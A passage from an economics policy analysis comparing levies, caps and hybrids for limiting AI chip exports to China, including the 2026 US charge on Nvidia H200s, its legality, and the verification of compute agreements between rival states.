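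Critics say the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that by keeping Nvidia out, Washington may be giving Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon guaranteed customers, which subsidies never could. A company with such customers can spend more on research and factories, and the customers have a reason to adapt their software to its chips. Kok and colleagues likewise report that the November rule is pushing Chinese firms towards home-made chips, even as it slows their development of AI models.

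Supporters of the controls, such as CFR, reply that Chinese companies can't make good chips in large numbers, whatever the demand. CFR points out that American rules stop Chinese designers from having their chips made in foreign factories. It also cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that an earlier Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. While memory is scarce, extra demand raises Huawei's prices more than its output, so controls do little to increase Chinese production in the next year or two. But the higher profits can pay for memory plants and better manufacturing processes that matter later. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen sharply since the controls began, but this doesn't show how large that later effect is, because Beijing was also restricting Nvidia's sales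 during the same period and had wanted its own chip industry since long before 2022.

A levy and a cap that let in the same number of American chips raise the average price in China equally, so on average they give Huawei the same protection. A levy may help Huawei more, because a steady $14,000 price advantage makes a new factory easier to justify than one that swings between $8,000 and $20,000.

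Chinese production affects the slopes in much the same way as smuggling, but more slowly. Over a few months, output hardly responds to price, so this source leaves γ close to 1. Over several years, new factories flatten the benefit slope for American chips and lower γ. A second reason the harm slope falls is that Chinese chips enlarge the stock that exports add to. By the doubling test, if marginal harm stays at $14,000 and exports at 800,000, raising the rival's own stock from 800,000 chips to 2 million cuts the harm slope by 43%.

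If strict limits now cause the rival to build factories that lower γ later, each chip withheld today makes future limits less effective. This is a reason to set a somewhat lower levy or a larger cap from the start. The reason is weaker if the rival would have built the factories anyway, and Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that it would have built many of them.

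## Combining a levy with a cap

A government can charge a levy on every chip and also cap the total sold. The levy restrains sales when demand is weak, and the cap restrains them when demand is strong. In theory, this combination can work better than either one alone. The United States has used a version of this since January 2026, with a 25% charge on Nvidia's H200 and a limit on how many China may buy.

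### How the two rules fit together

In the base case of the running example, the best quantity is 600,000 chips when demand is weak and 1 million when it is strong. Suppose the government charges $12,000 per chip and caps sales at 1 million.

- When demand is weak, buyers take (24 − 12) / 2 = 6, or 600,000 chips, and the cap has no effect.
- When demand is strong, they would take (36 − 12) / 2 = 12, or 1.2 million, but the cap stops sales at 1 million. Buyers bid the premium over cost up to $16,000, which is also the harm that the millionth chip does.

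| Rule | Sales in weak demand | Sales in strong demand | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of $14,000 | 500,000 | 1,100,000 | $150m |
| Cap of 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | $600m |
| Levy of $12,000 and cap of 1 million | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | $0 |

The government finds these settings by considering strong and weak demand separately. The cap is the best quantity for strong demand. The levy is 6 + 6 = 12, the marginal harm at the best quantity for weak demand.

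Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed this kind of mixture for pollution, combining tradable permits with a minimum and a maximum price. Christiansen and Smith (2013), in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty*, report that with well-chosen settings, the mixture does better than a price or a quantity limit alone. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, explains that it should never do worse because it includes both as special cases. For chips, the mixture becomes a pure levy if the cap is too high to matter and a pure cap if the levy is zero.

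An auction can combine a levy with a cap. If the government offers 1 million chip licences with a minimum bid of $12,000, it sells 600,000 at the minimum when demand is weak and all of them at $16,000 when demand is strong. If it instead charges a $12,000 levy and gives the licences away, the holders keep the $4,000 difference per chip when demand is strong, or $4 billion in total. Both versions assume many competing sellers, but Nvidia is dominant and could win most of the licences at the minimum bid.

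The hybrid also suits a government that fears sales crossing a known danger line at 1 million chips. In the earlier example with a small chance of a huge surge in demand, the government had to choose between a levy that failed to stop the surge and an 800,000-chip cap that lost an average of $600 million per ordinary year. The hybrid holds sales to 1 million even in the surge and loses nothing in ordinary years.

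The hybrid's advantage depends on the harm slope. With two possible levels of demand, the hybrid removes the whole loss, so its advantage over the better single instrument equals the loss under that instrument. The advantage is zero when harm is flat, because a levy alone leaves no loss. It is $150 million when the harm slope is 1, rises to $450 million at a slope of 2, where the levy and the cap perform equally well, and falls to $225 million at a slope of 6. A government that can't tell whether a levy or a cap is better therefore has the most to gain from using both.

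The hybrid also performs fairly well if the government has misjudged how harm and demand are related. Suppose each chip does $2,000 more harm than expected when demand is strong and $2,000 less when it is weak. In either case, the hybrid above misses the best quantity by 67,000 chips and loses $67 million, compared with $267 million for the best cap and $417 million for the best levy.

### When demand can take more than two values

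The hybrid fits perfectly in the table only because it has two settings and demand has two possible values. If average demand is also possible and all three levels are equally likely, the best quantities are 600,000, 800,000 and 1 million chips, and no single levy and cap can produce all three. The best pair, a $13,000 levy with a cap of 1 million, loses $25 million on average, compared with $100 million for a levy alone and $400 million for a cap alone.

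The fit would be perfect again if the government charged $12,000 for each of the first 800,000 chips and offered extra licences at $16,000. Buyers would take 600,000 chips when demand is weak, 800,000 when it is average, and 1 million when it is strong, because some would then pay the higher price. This is Roberts and Spence's full scheme, with a minimum price, a quota and a maximum price.

If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between weak and strong, the best hybrid is a levy of about $13,300 with a cap of 933,000 chips. It loses $22 million on average, compared with $50 million for the best levy and $200 million for the best cap. This improvement is clear but small compared with the roughly $7.4 billion gained by having a sensible limit instead of none.

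Adding price steps brings the policy closer to the ideal, in which the price equals marginal harm at every quantity. The price would start at $6,000 and rise by $1,000 for every 100,000 chips sold, and buyers would stop at the best quantity whatever demand turned out to be. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, show that such a schedule works perfectly for a single polluter. If several firms each face their own schedule, large firms pay more for their last unit than small ones, so some of the gain is lost unless firms can trade. For chips, the price would have to depend on total sales to the rival rather than on each company's purchases.

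The schedule deals only with uncertainty about demand. Officials still have to know how harm rises with compute, and if they have the harm curve wrong, adding price steps will only make the schedule follow the wrong curve more closely.

If officials sell unlimited extra chip licences at the maximum price of $16,000, the rare surge in the earlier example leads to 2.2 million sales, well over the danger line. *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) describes a related problem with pollution permits. Firms that expect a stricter rule will buy as many extra permits as they can at today's maximum price and save them. The paper proposes limiting the extra permits to a fixed reserve, perhaps 10% to 20% of the yearly cap. For chips, a reserve of 200,000 licences on top of the first 800,000 would limit total sales to 1 million in any surge.

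Evidence on how much hybrids add comes mainly from simulations of climate policy. Pizer ran a model of the world economy thousands of times with different assumptions about growth, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The best tax produced an expected gain of $337 billion and the best permit system $69 billion. The best hybrid was only slightly better than the tax. This is because one year's emissions hardly change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so each additional ton does almost the same damage. If each additional chip also does about the same harm, adding a cap to a well-chosen levy will achieve little.

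Hybrids were much more useful in Pizer's model when the government had chosen a bad target. Holding emissions at their 1990 level regardless of cost led to a loss of more than $3 trillion, but letting firms buy extra permits at $50 per ton of carbon turned that into a gain of $146 billion. For chips, the more likely mistake may be a levy that is too low. In the base case, a $7,000 levy on its own falls about $2 billion short of the ideal on average. Adding a cap of 1 million chips reduces the shortfall to about $470 million.

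### The American charge and cap on the H200

Two legal documents created the American arrangement. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, and began to judge each application on its merits. The total processing performance of any model sold to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same model since it went on sale. Exporters must also certify that:

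- the sales won't come at American customers' expense;
- the chips aren't for military use, and the buyer screens anyone who uses them remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

The charge came from a presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026). It puts a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips but exempts nearly every use inside the United States, including data centres, research and start-ups. It also rules out "drawback", the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The testing requirement brings the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, so the duty works as a charge on exports.

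CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates how many chips the cap would allow. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and CNAS assumed that 85% went to American customers. The cap would permit half that number, or 850,000, for China. Including AMD's comparable chip, the total is equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice the computing power that CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If officials also licensed the older and weaker chips that the rule covers but the duty doesn't, the total could reach 2.3 million.

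This cap is odd by the standards of the theory because it depends on what Americans bought in the past, which has no clear connection to the harm from Chinese purchases. Americans have mostly moved on to newer chips, so the limit for the H200 is nearly fixed, but each newly permitted model would bring its own allowance. CNAS also points out that the administration can change the rule at any time, and doubts that anyone can enforce the certifications, since a company in China can pass chips to another company or give it remote access to them.

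The levy also seems too low to reduce sales in a hybrid. In the running example, buyers would take about 860,000 chips with a $6,750 levy on a $27,000 H200, even when demand was weak. With a cap of 800,000, sales would be the same with or without the levy, which would only move money from sellers or buyers to the treasury. The levy would have to exceed $8,000 to reduce sales below that cap when demand was weak.

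### Few sales, with several limits at once

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in November 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and officials had approved more than 879,000. Nearly 580,000 of these were H200s (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Officials granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records marked them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

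| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million |
| Approved, Nvidia and AMD | about 880,000 |
| Approved, H200 only | nearly 580,000 |
| H200s that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would buy at $27,000 each | about 89,000 |

The last row is a rough conversion of Nvidia's licensed sales from the one quarter in which it disclosed substantial ones. It is hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those as sales to China.

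Officials approved only about two-thirds as many H200s as CNAS thought the 50% rule would allow. Their decisions on individual licences seem to have restricted sales more than the formal cap did, at least up to May. They still approved sales to companies with alleged military links. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), officials authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Defense Department lists both as Chinese military companies, although it added some approved buyers to its list only after they had received their licences.

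Beijing also restricted purchases. CNAS reports that Beijing used customs officers and informal guidance to companies instead of a formal ban, while discussing exceptions for universities and research. China had similarly used customs inspections to limit fertilizer exports in 2021. CNAS suggests that the ambiguity gave Beijing leverage before a summit with President Trump, kept buyers interested in Huawei, and left the government free to cut off American chips later.

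The H200 is a poor test of a levy because so many other restrictions apply. Sales can't exceed the smallest of four quantities: what buyers want at the taxed price, what the cap allows, what American officials license and what Beijing lets in. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that demand at the taxed price was large, even if some companies asked for more than they needed. Low sales are therefore no evidence that a 25% charge deters buyers, and they don't help estimate the benefit slope. A comparison with the 15% charge of 2025 doesn't help either, because that charge applied to the H20, a different and weaker chip.

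A better test would require officials to change the rate while licences were plentiful and Beijing did not interfere with purchases. Without that, the episode supports only modest conclusions. A government can attach a charge to licensed chips and find companies willing to pay it, but it can't rely on the revenue when the rival's government also controls the purchases. Twenty-five percent of $2.4 billion is $600 million, about half a percent of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter.

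When Beijing limits purchases, Washington could raise the levy substantially without reducing sales. Suppose Beijing lets in only 100,000 chips in the running example and demand is average. The last buyer would be willing to pay $28,000 above cost, so any levy up to that amount would leave sales unchanged. It would affect only how the two countries and the seller divide the scarcity rent.

### A rate set by bargaining

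Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that President Trump had asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had then decided on 25%, which Huang accepted. Trump had also negotiated the earlier charge on the H20, asking for 20% and settling for 15%, according to the Tax Policy Center.

The levy should match the harm from the last chip worth selling, but neither negotiation seems to have involved an estimate of that harm. On a $27,000 chip, Trump's opening demand of 50% would be $13,500, Huang's offer of 15% would be $4,050, and the final rate of 25% would be $6,750. In the running example, where the best levy is $14,000, average sales under those charges would be about 825,000, 1.3 million and 1.16 million chips, respectively. The example's numbers are invented, so they don't prove that 50% was right, but they illustrate how much a few minutes of bargaining can change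 the number of chips sold.

Another drawback of a percentage charge is that it follows a chip's price rather than its computing power. If the H200's price fell to $18,000 as it aged, the charge would fall from $6,750 to $4,500. That would make sense only if the chip became less dangerous at the same pace. The charge could also be lower per unit of compute on newer chips. Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% on its more advanced Blackwell chips. On the Institute for Progress's figures, the B200, a Blackwell chip, provides about 2.3 times as much computing power as the H200. If it sold for $40,000, the charge would be $10,000, or about $4,400 for each H200's worth of compute, compared with $6,750 for the H200 itself before its price fell.

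The bureau could avoid this by charging for each point of total processing performance, the unit it already uses for the cap. But a percentage levy has one advantage when a cap is holding sales down. If strong demand pushes up the price, the treasury automatically collects a quarter of the increase, which would otherwise all go to the licence holders.

### Whether the charge is legal

The Constitution bans taxes on "Articles exported from any State". The trade specialist William Reinsch discussed the 15% deal in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* and identified a possible way around the ban. TSMC makes many of the chips in Taiwan, and those shipped straight from there to China are not exports from any American state. The companies could also argue that they were paying a share of revenue rather than a tax on each chip, though Reinsch thought past cases made that argument unlikely to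 succeed.

Courts have treated a fee as a tax before. Although Congress had approved a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports, the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998 because it had the characteristics of a tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*.

The 2026 version gives up the Taiwan argument, since the chips now leave from the United States, but it lets the government call the charge an import duty, which the Constitution allows. Whether that works probably depends on whether a court looks at where officials collect the money or at who ends up paying it. Because domestic users are exempt and the duty isn't refunded on re-export, it is easy to argue that the charge falls on exports. Reason also notes that a trade deal with Taiwan lets chipmakers that invest in American factories import some chips duty-free, and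 that H200s bound for China might qualify.

A second barrier applies wherever the chips are shipped from. The U.S. Code forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quotes Kendler, a former official now at the law firm Mayer Brown, who called the legal authority for the 2025 deal "murky" even if the payments were side agreements. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the 25% charge is both an illegal licence fee and a tax that only Congress can impose. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) criticizes the 15% deal but says it might survive in court.

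A ruling may be slow because it is unclear who could sue. Reinsch observes that the obvious candidates are the companies, which have already agreed to pay. Legal doubt still weakens the levy. A buyer or seller that expects a court to strike it down has a reason to wait, and a government that loses it would have only licences left. Congress could remove the bar on licence fees by passing a new law, but a tax on exports would require a constitutional amendment. An American levy will therefore need either an indirect design like this one or a cap to fall back on.

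### Whether revenue weakens resolve

Critics also worry that a government earning money from chip sales will want more sales. Reinsch wrote that the 2025 deal put American security "up for sale" and encouraged other companies to buy the rules they wanted. The Tax Policy Center warned that officials could favour firms that pay the government, or grant exceptions to those with political influence. The concern extends beyond chips because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" for other industries.

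The running example suggests that this temptation does the most damage when the harm slope is steep. With average demand, the levy that raises the most money is $15,000, which allows 750,000 sales. In the base case, the best levy is $14,000, so a treasury that chose $15,000 would be slightly too strict and do almost no damage. If the harm slope is 4, the best levy is $22,000 and the best quantity is 400,000 chips. Choosing $15,000 would then raise $2.45 billion more than the best levy, but it would allow almost twice as many chips and reduce the public's net gain by about $3.7 billion.

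A levy set to raise revenue always allows half of what buyers would take without limits. Seeking revenue therefore loosens the policy only when the best quantity is below that level, which is when harm is serious enough to call for strict limits. A ban also becomes better than unlimited sales at roughly that point.

The sums so far are too small to influence a government the size of America's much. One Wall Street firm estimated that the H20 deal would raise about $2 billion. But the temptation could grow. Huang puts the Chinese market that Nvidia has left behind at about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion. Trump has also said he has considered taking a government stake in Nvidia, which would give Washington an interest in all the company's profits.

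Revenue can strengthen a government's resolve on enforcement, though not its resolve to refuse licences. Pizer cites an argument by the economists Warwick McKibbin and Peter Wilcoxen that selling extra pollution permits gives governments a financial reason to monitor and enforce the rules. Likewise, smugglers pay no duty on their chips, so a government that depends on the revenue has more reason to pursue them.

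Supporters defend the sales more often than the charge. By Reinsch's account, they argue that the H20 was below Washington's own performance limit, so it should not count as a threat. They also argue that wide sales could make American technology the world standard and pay for the next generation of chips. Reinsch doubts that either selling or refusing to sell will change Beijing's plans, because Beijing is determined to develop its own technology.

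The charge could be defended on the grounds that the government was going to approve the sales anyway, so collecting something for the harm was better than collecting nothing. That argument is sound if the number of licences was settled first, but the order of events in 2025 counts against this. By the Tax Policy Center's account, the administration announced in July that it would approve H20 sales but held back the licences. Huang agreed to pay on 6 August, and the licences followed two days later. A government could address the suspicion that payment influences licensing by having one agency set the number of chips on security grounds and another collect the charge at a published rate. The Progressive Policy Institute similarly argues that officials should base such decisions on impartial analysis and objective security criteria.

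### Tying the limit to China's own chips

AI Frontiers' commentary *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (April 2026) proposes a different kind of cap, under which American companies could sell China only chips about as good as the best it makes in commercial quantities. The cap would also limit the number sold, so that the United States kept about eight or nine times as much total AI compute as China. The commentary estimates the current ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and argues that the 50% rule is too generous. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

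A limit of this kind is closer to the source of the harm than one based on past American purchases. It counts the rival's whole stock, including home-made and smuggled chips, so a chip from any source leaves room for one fewer legal import. An ordinary cap lets smuggled chips add to the total. The difficulty is that officials have to know the stock. If the United States has U chips, China has S and the chosen ratio is R, then:

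permitted sales = U / R − S

Suppose the United States has 40 million chips and China has 4 million. A ratio of 8 permits 1 million sales, a ratio of 9 about 440,000, and a ratio of 10 none. If China instead has 4.6 million, a ratio of 8 permits only 400,000 sales, so underestimating the stock by 13% leads to two and a half times the right number. Actual estimates differ by much more. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Moolenaar's rule would be especially sensitive because estimates of the current ratio fall on both sides of his threshold, so the choice of estimate alone could determine whether sales are allowed or banned.

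AI Frontiers acknowledges these problems. It adds that any error in the annual estimate Moolenaar wants from the intelligence agencies would affect a year's worth of orders, and that the chips would stay in use even longer. It proposes a cautious ratio if letting too many chips through is the greater danger.

A ratio is also the right target only if harm depends on relative strength. CNAS notes that American compute has been growing about threefold a year. If it grew from 40 million chips to 120 million, an 8-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute would allow China a total of 15 million, up from 5 million. That might be acceptable in a military contest where only the balance matters, but it would be far too many if the harm came from cyber attacks whose number depends on China's own compute.

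Whether a chip matches the quality of Chinese chips is also hard to measure. AI Frontiers calculates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so it would have failed the test. Estimates of the performance of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 range from half that of an H100 to somewhere between an H100 and an H200. Officials would have to decide which estimate to believe, and Nvidia and its critics would favour different ones.

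None of these proposals includes a levy, but adding one would make mistakes in the cap less costly. If officials in the base case overestimate how many chips they can safely allow and set the cap at 1.6 million instead of 1 million, the average loss is $5.4 billion without a levy. Adding a $12,000 levy reduces that loss to $300 million, because buyers then take no more than 1.2 million chips even when demand is strong.

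## Levies and caps when rivals limit their own compute

American limits on chip sales restrain only China. But China has reason to fear American AI too, and each state might hold back its own developers if the other did the same. They have not yet agreed to do so. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how that would work. Neither agreement, as reported, limits compute.

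Suppose two states each have developers with the average demand of the running example, and each state's chips harm only the other state. Without limits, each state's developers buy 1.5 million chips. The table shows one state's net gain, which is its developers' benefit minus the harm from the other state's chips.

| | Other state keeps to 800,000 chips | Other state buys 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
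| This state keeps to 800,000 | $9.6bn | −$2.65bn |
| This state buys 1.5 million | $14.5bn | $2.25bn |

Both states do better with limits than without them, but each does best if it alone breaks them. So the choice between a levy and a cap depends partly on which one lets each state check that the other is complying.

### Handing the levy back

Suppose the two states agree that each will charge its own developers $14,000 per chip. Each government collects the money from its own developers, so it can return it to them through tax credits, research contracts or cheap electricity. A flat refund that doesn't depend on purchases doesn't weaken the levy, because developers still pay the full amount on each additional chip. Similarly, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, finds that subscription-based fees don't affect how much firms produce. But a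 refund that grows with purchases cancels the levy. If the government returns all the revenue this way, developers buy 1.5 million chips, and the refunds cost the treasury only what the levy raised. By contrast, a state that subsidises its companies to offset a foreign levy loses that money to the exporter.

Tax records alone wouldn't expose the refund. An honest government would collect $11.2 billion, while the cheating one would collect $21 billion before refunds and so appear to be taxing more heavily. Counting chips would expose a full refund but not necessarily a partial one. If the government returns $6,000 of the $14,000, its developers buy 1.1 million chips when demand is average. Developers paying the full tax would buy the same number when demand was strong, so the other state couldn't tell a partial refund from strong demand. A cap of 800,000 chips avoids this ambiguity because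 any chip above it is a violation, whatever the demand.

In the base case, the flexibility of an honestly applied levy makes it worth $450 million more to each state than a cap, on average. But if the agreement collapses, each state loses about $7.35 billion. A 6% chance that suspicion about refunds would make the agreement collapse is therefore enough to cancel the levy's advantage over a cap that was sure to hold.

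Each state could instead pay its levy to the other. A government that subsidised its developers to buy 1.5 million chips would then gain $4.9 billion from the extra chips but owe its rival another $9.8 billion, so it would lose money by cheating. The rival would still have to count the chips to know what it was owed. Congress also seems unlikely to send billions of dollars a year to Beijing, even if Beijing sent as much back.

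### Finding the chips

A cap is easier to check than a levy only if inspectors can find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this work into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory because so few companies make advanced chips, or the memory and machines needed to produce them. If monitoring left doubts about a known data centre, its operator could shut it down.

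Hidden data centres are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, though. Epoch AI, which has looked only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips.

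Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because these sites need unusually large cooling equipment. In its test, one program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is hiding its chips.

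How much hidden chips matter depends on the source of the harm. If the harm comes from a rival's total compute, 10,000 hidden chips on top of a cap of 800,000 add only about $140 million of harm in the base case. If a small cluster can train a dangerous system, which could soon be possible, the same chips could defeat the purpose of the agreement. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today will need only 10,000 in about 15 months.

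A treaty would therefore have to tighten its limits regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on the compute in any one training run, backed by a chip registry, production quotas and audits. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a new model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. Researchers disagree about where the limit should start. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed prohibitions that begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A prohibition beginning at 10^27 would have stopped few if any of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, most of which took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

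Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical obstacles and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A chip limit also leaves people free to look for better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is an early study of whether states could verify limits on that research too.

### How long an agreement could last

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a state caught in time loses its advantage because the other state also abandons the limit. In the example above, the cheating state then gains $2.25 billion instead of $14.5 billion, so cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches 40%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses different invented payoffs and finds that a 32% chance is enough. At 32%, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in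 three.

The longer a pause lasts, the harder it is to detect a breach in time. Gan models two countries that pause research on more capable AI while their stocks of chips keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of compliance, it needs only 5.7 months because it has more chips, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. Inspectors then have less time to detect a breach, so the countries must spend more on monitoring.

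Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, a voluntary agreement is therefore possible for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. These figures depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts.

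The response time in Gan's model shrinks because compute grows, which is a reason to cap chips as well as pause research. If neither country could add chips, the response time wouldn't shrink. A levy is a weaker safeguard, because developers will pay more for chips as AI becomes more useful, so the stock will keep growing unless the governments keep raising the rate. Better algorithms could still shorten the response time under a cap or a levy.

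Export controls make such an agreement easier to police by keeping the rival short of chips, but they may also make the rival less willing to comply. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control in an unrestricted race from 50% to 55%, the follower gains less from restraint, and the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19.

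Gan's calculation leaves out the security risk of inspection. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre is following the rules may also learn how to sabotage it.

### Whether dearer compute makes developers safer

A levy at home also affects how much developers spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a theoretical model. Developers race for a prize and buy compute at a common price. Each divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. If X is the compute a developer spends on performance and Y the compute it spends on safety, then:

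performance = B × X^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × Y^α × performance^(−z)

A and B are constants, and α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent z shows how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. (Jensen and colleagues call it θ, the symbol used for demand in the running example.)

When compute becomes dearer, developers buy less of it for both purposes. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems make it less likely. If both amounts shrink to a fraction c of what they were, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − zβ). That number is above 1 only if zβ is greater than α. For identical developers, dearer compute therefore makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

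z > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is z = 1, and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. If a higher price makes the developer halve both kinds of spending, that chance rises to 85% when z is 2 and falls to 77% when z is 0.5. Nobody seems to have measured z for leading AI systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, which suggests that cheaper compute could sometimes increase safety, though chatbot behavior is weak evidence about systems that could cause a disaster.

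The results change when developers differ or pay different prices. A large enough discount for one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller discount can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. If one developer is better at turning compute into performance and safety is hard to maintain, a subsidy does less damage when it goes to that developer, although no subsidy may be better still.

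Subsidizing the more cautious developer is safer than subsidizing a competitor if the competitor believes safety is far easier than it is and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs about the difficulty of safety are closer, the subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the competitor cuts corners to keep up.

A refunded levy works like a discount for one country's developers. The model suggests that a modest refund could increase the risk of an accident as well as breaking the agreement. A refund large enough to make the other country give up the race could reduce accidents, but a great power is unlikely to give up just because its rival has cheaper chips. The model covers only accidents, not what a state might do deliberately with a safe and powerful system. Jensen and colleagues tested their results on a computer for many sets of values but did not prove them mathematically.

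Later work suggests that limiting speed may matter more than encouraging companies to devote more compute to safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Without a common rule, the race takes 18 months and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring every company to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers that chance to about 54%. Capping the share each company may use for capability research lowers it to about 4% and lengthens the race to 69 months. The starting figures come from a scenario rather than measurements.

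In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all companies. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race.

### When developers doubt the danger

Developers who pay a levy may think the government exaggerates the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows how this disagreement can make corrective taxes fail. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a few users first. The system may harm the public, and the developer is more optimistic about this risk than the regulator.

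A tax on the harm that actually occurs would work if the regulator and the developer had the same beliefs about that harm. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. A tax set in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, avoids this problem, but the developer's choice still depends on its private beliefs because it suffers part of the harm itself and values what it will learn from a release. To correct for those beliefs, the regulator would have to know them, and a developer would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower rate. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a limit on the number of test users, followed by approval or withdrawal, gives the best result, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

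Their argument applies fully to a charge for realised harm, but only partly to a charge per chip. Suppose the regulator expects the last chip to do $14,000 of harm, but developers expect to pay only $4,000 per chip in damages. In the base case with average demand, developers would buy 1.3 million chips instead of 800,000. If they have to pay $14,000 per chip at purchase, they buy 800,000 whatever they believe about the danger to others. A tax set in advance also leads to the right decision in the second period of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, when there is nothing left to learn, because the regulator can set it to zero for a safe system and high enough to prevent the release of a harmful one.

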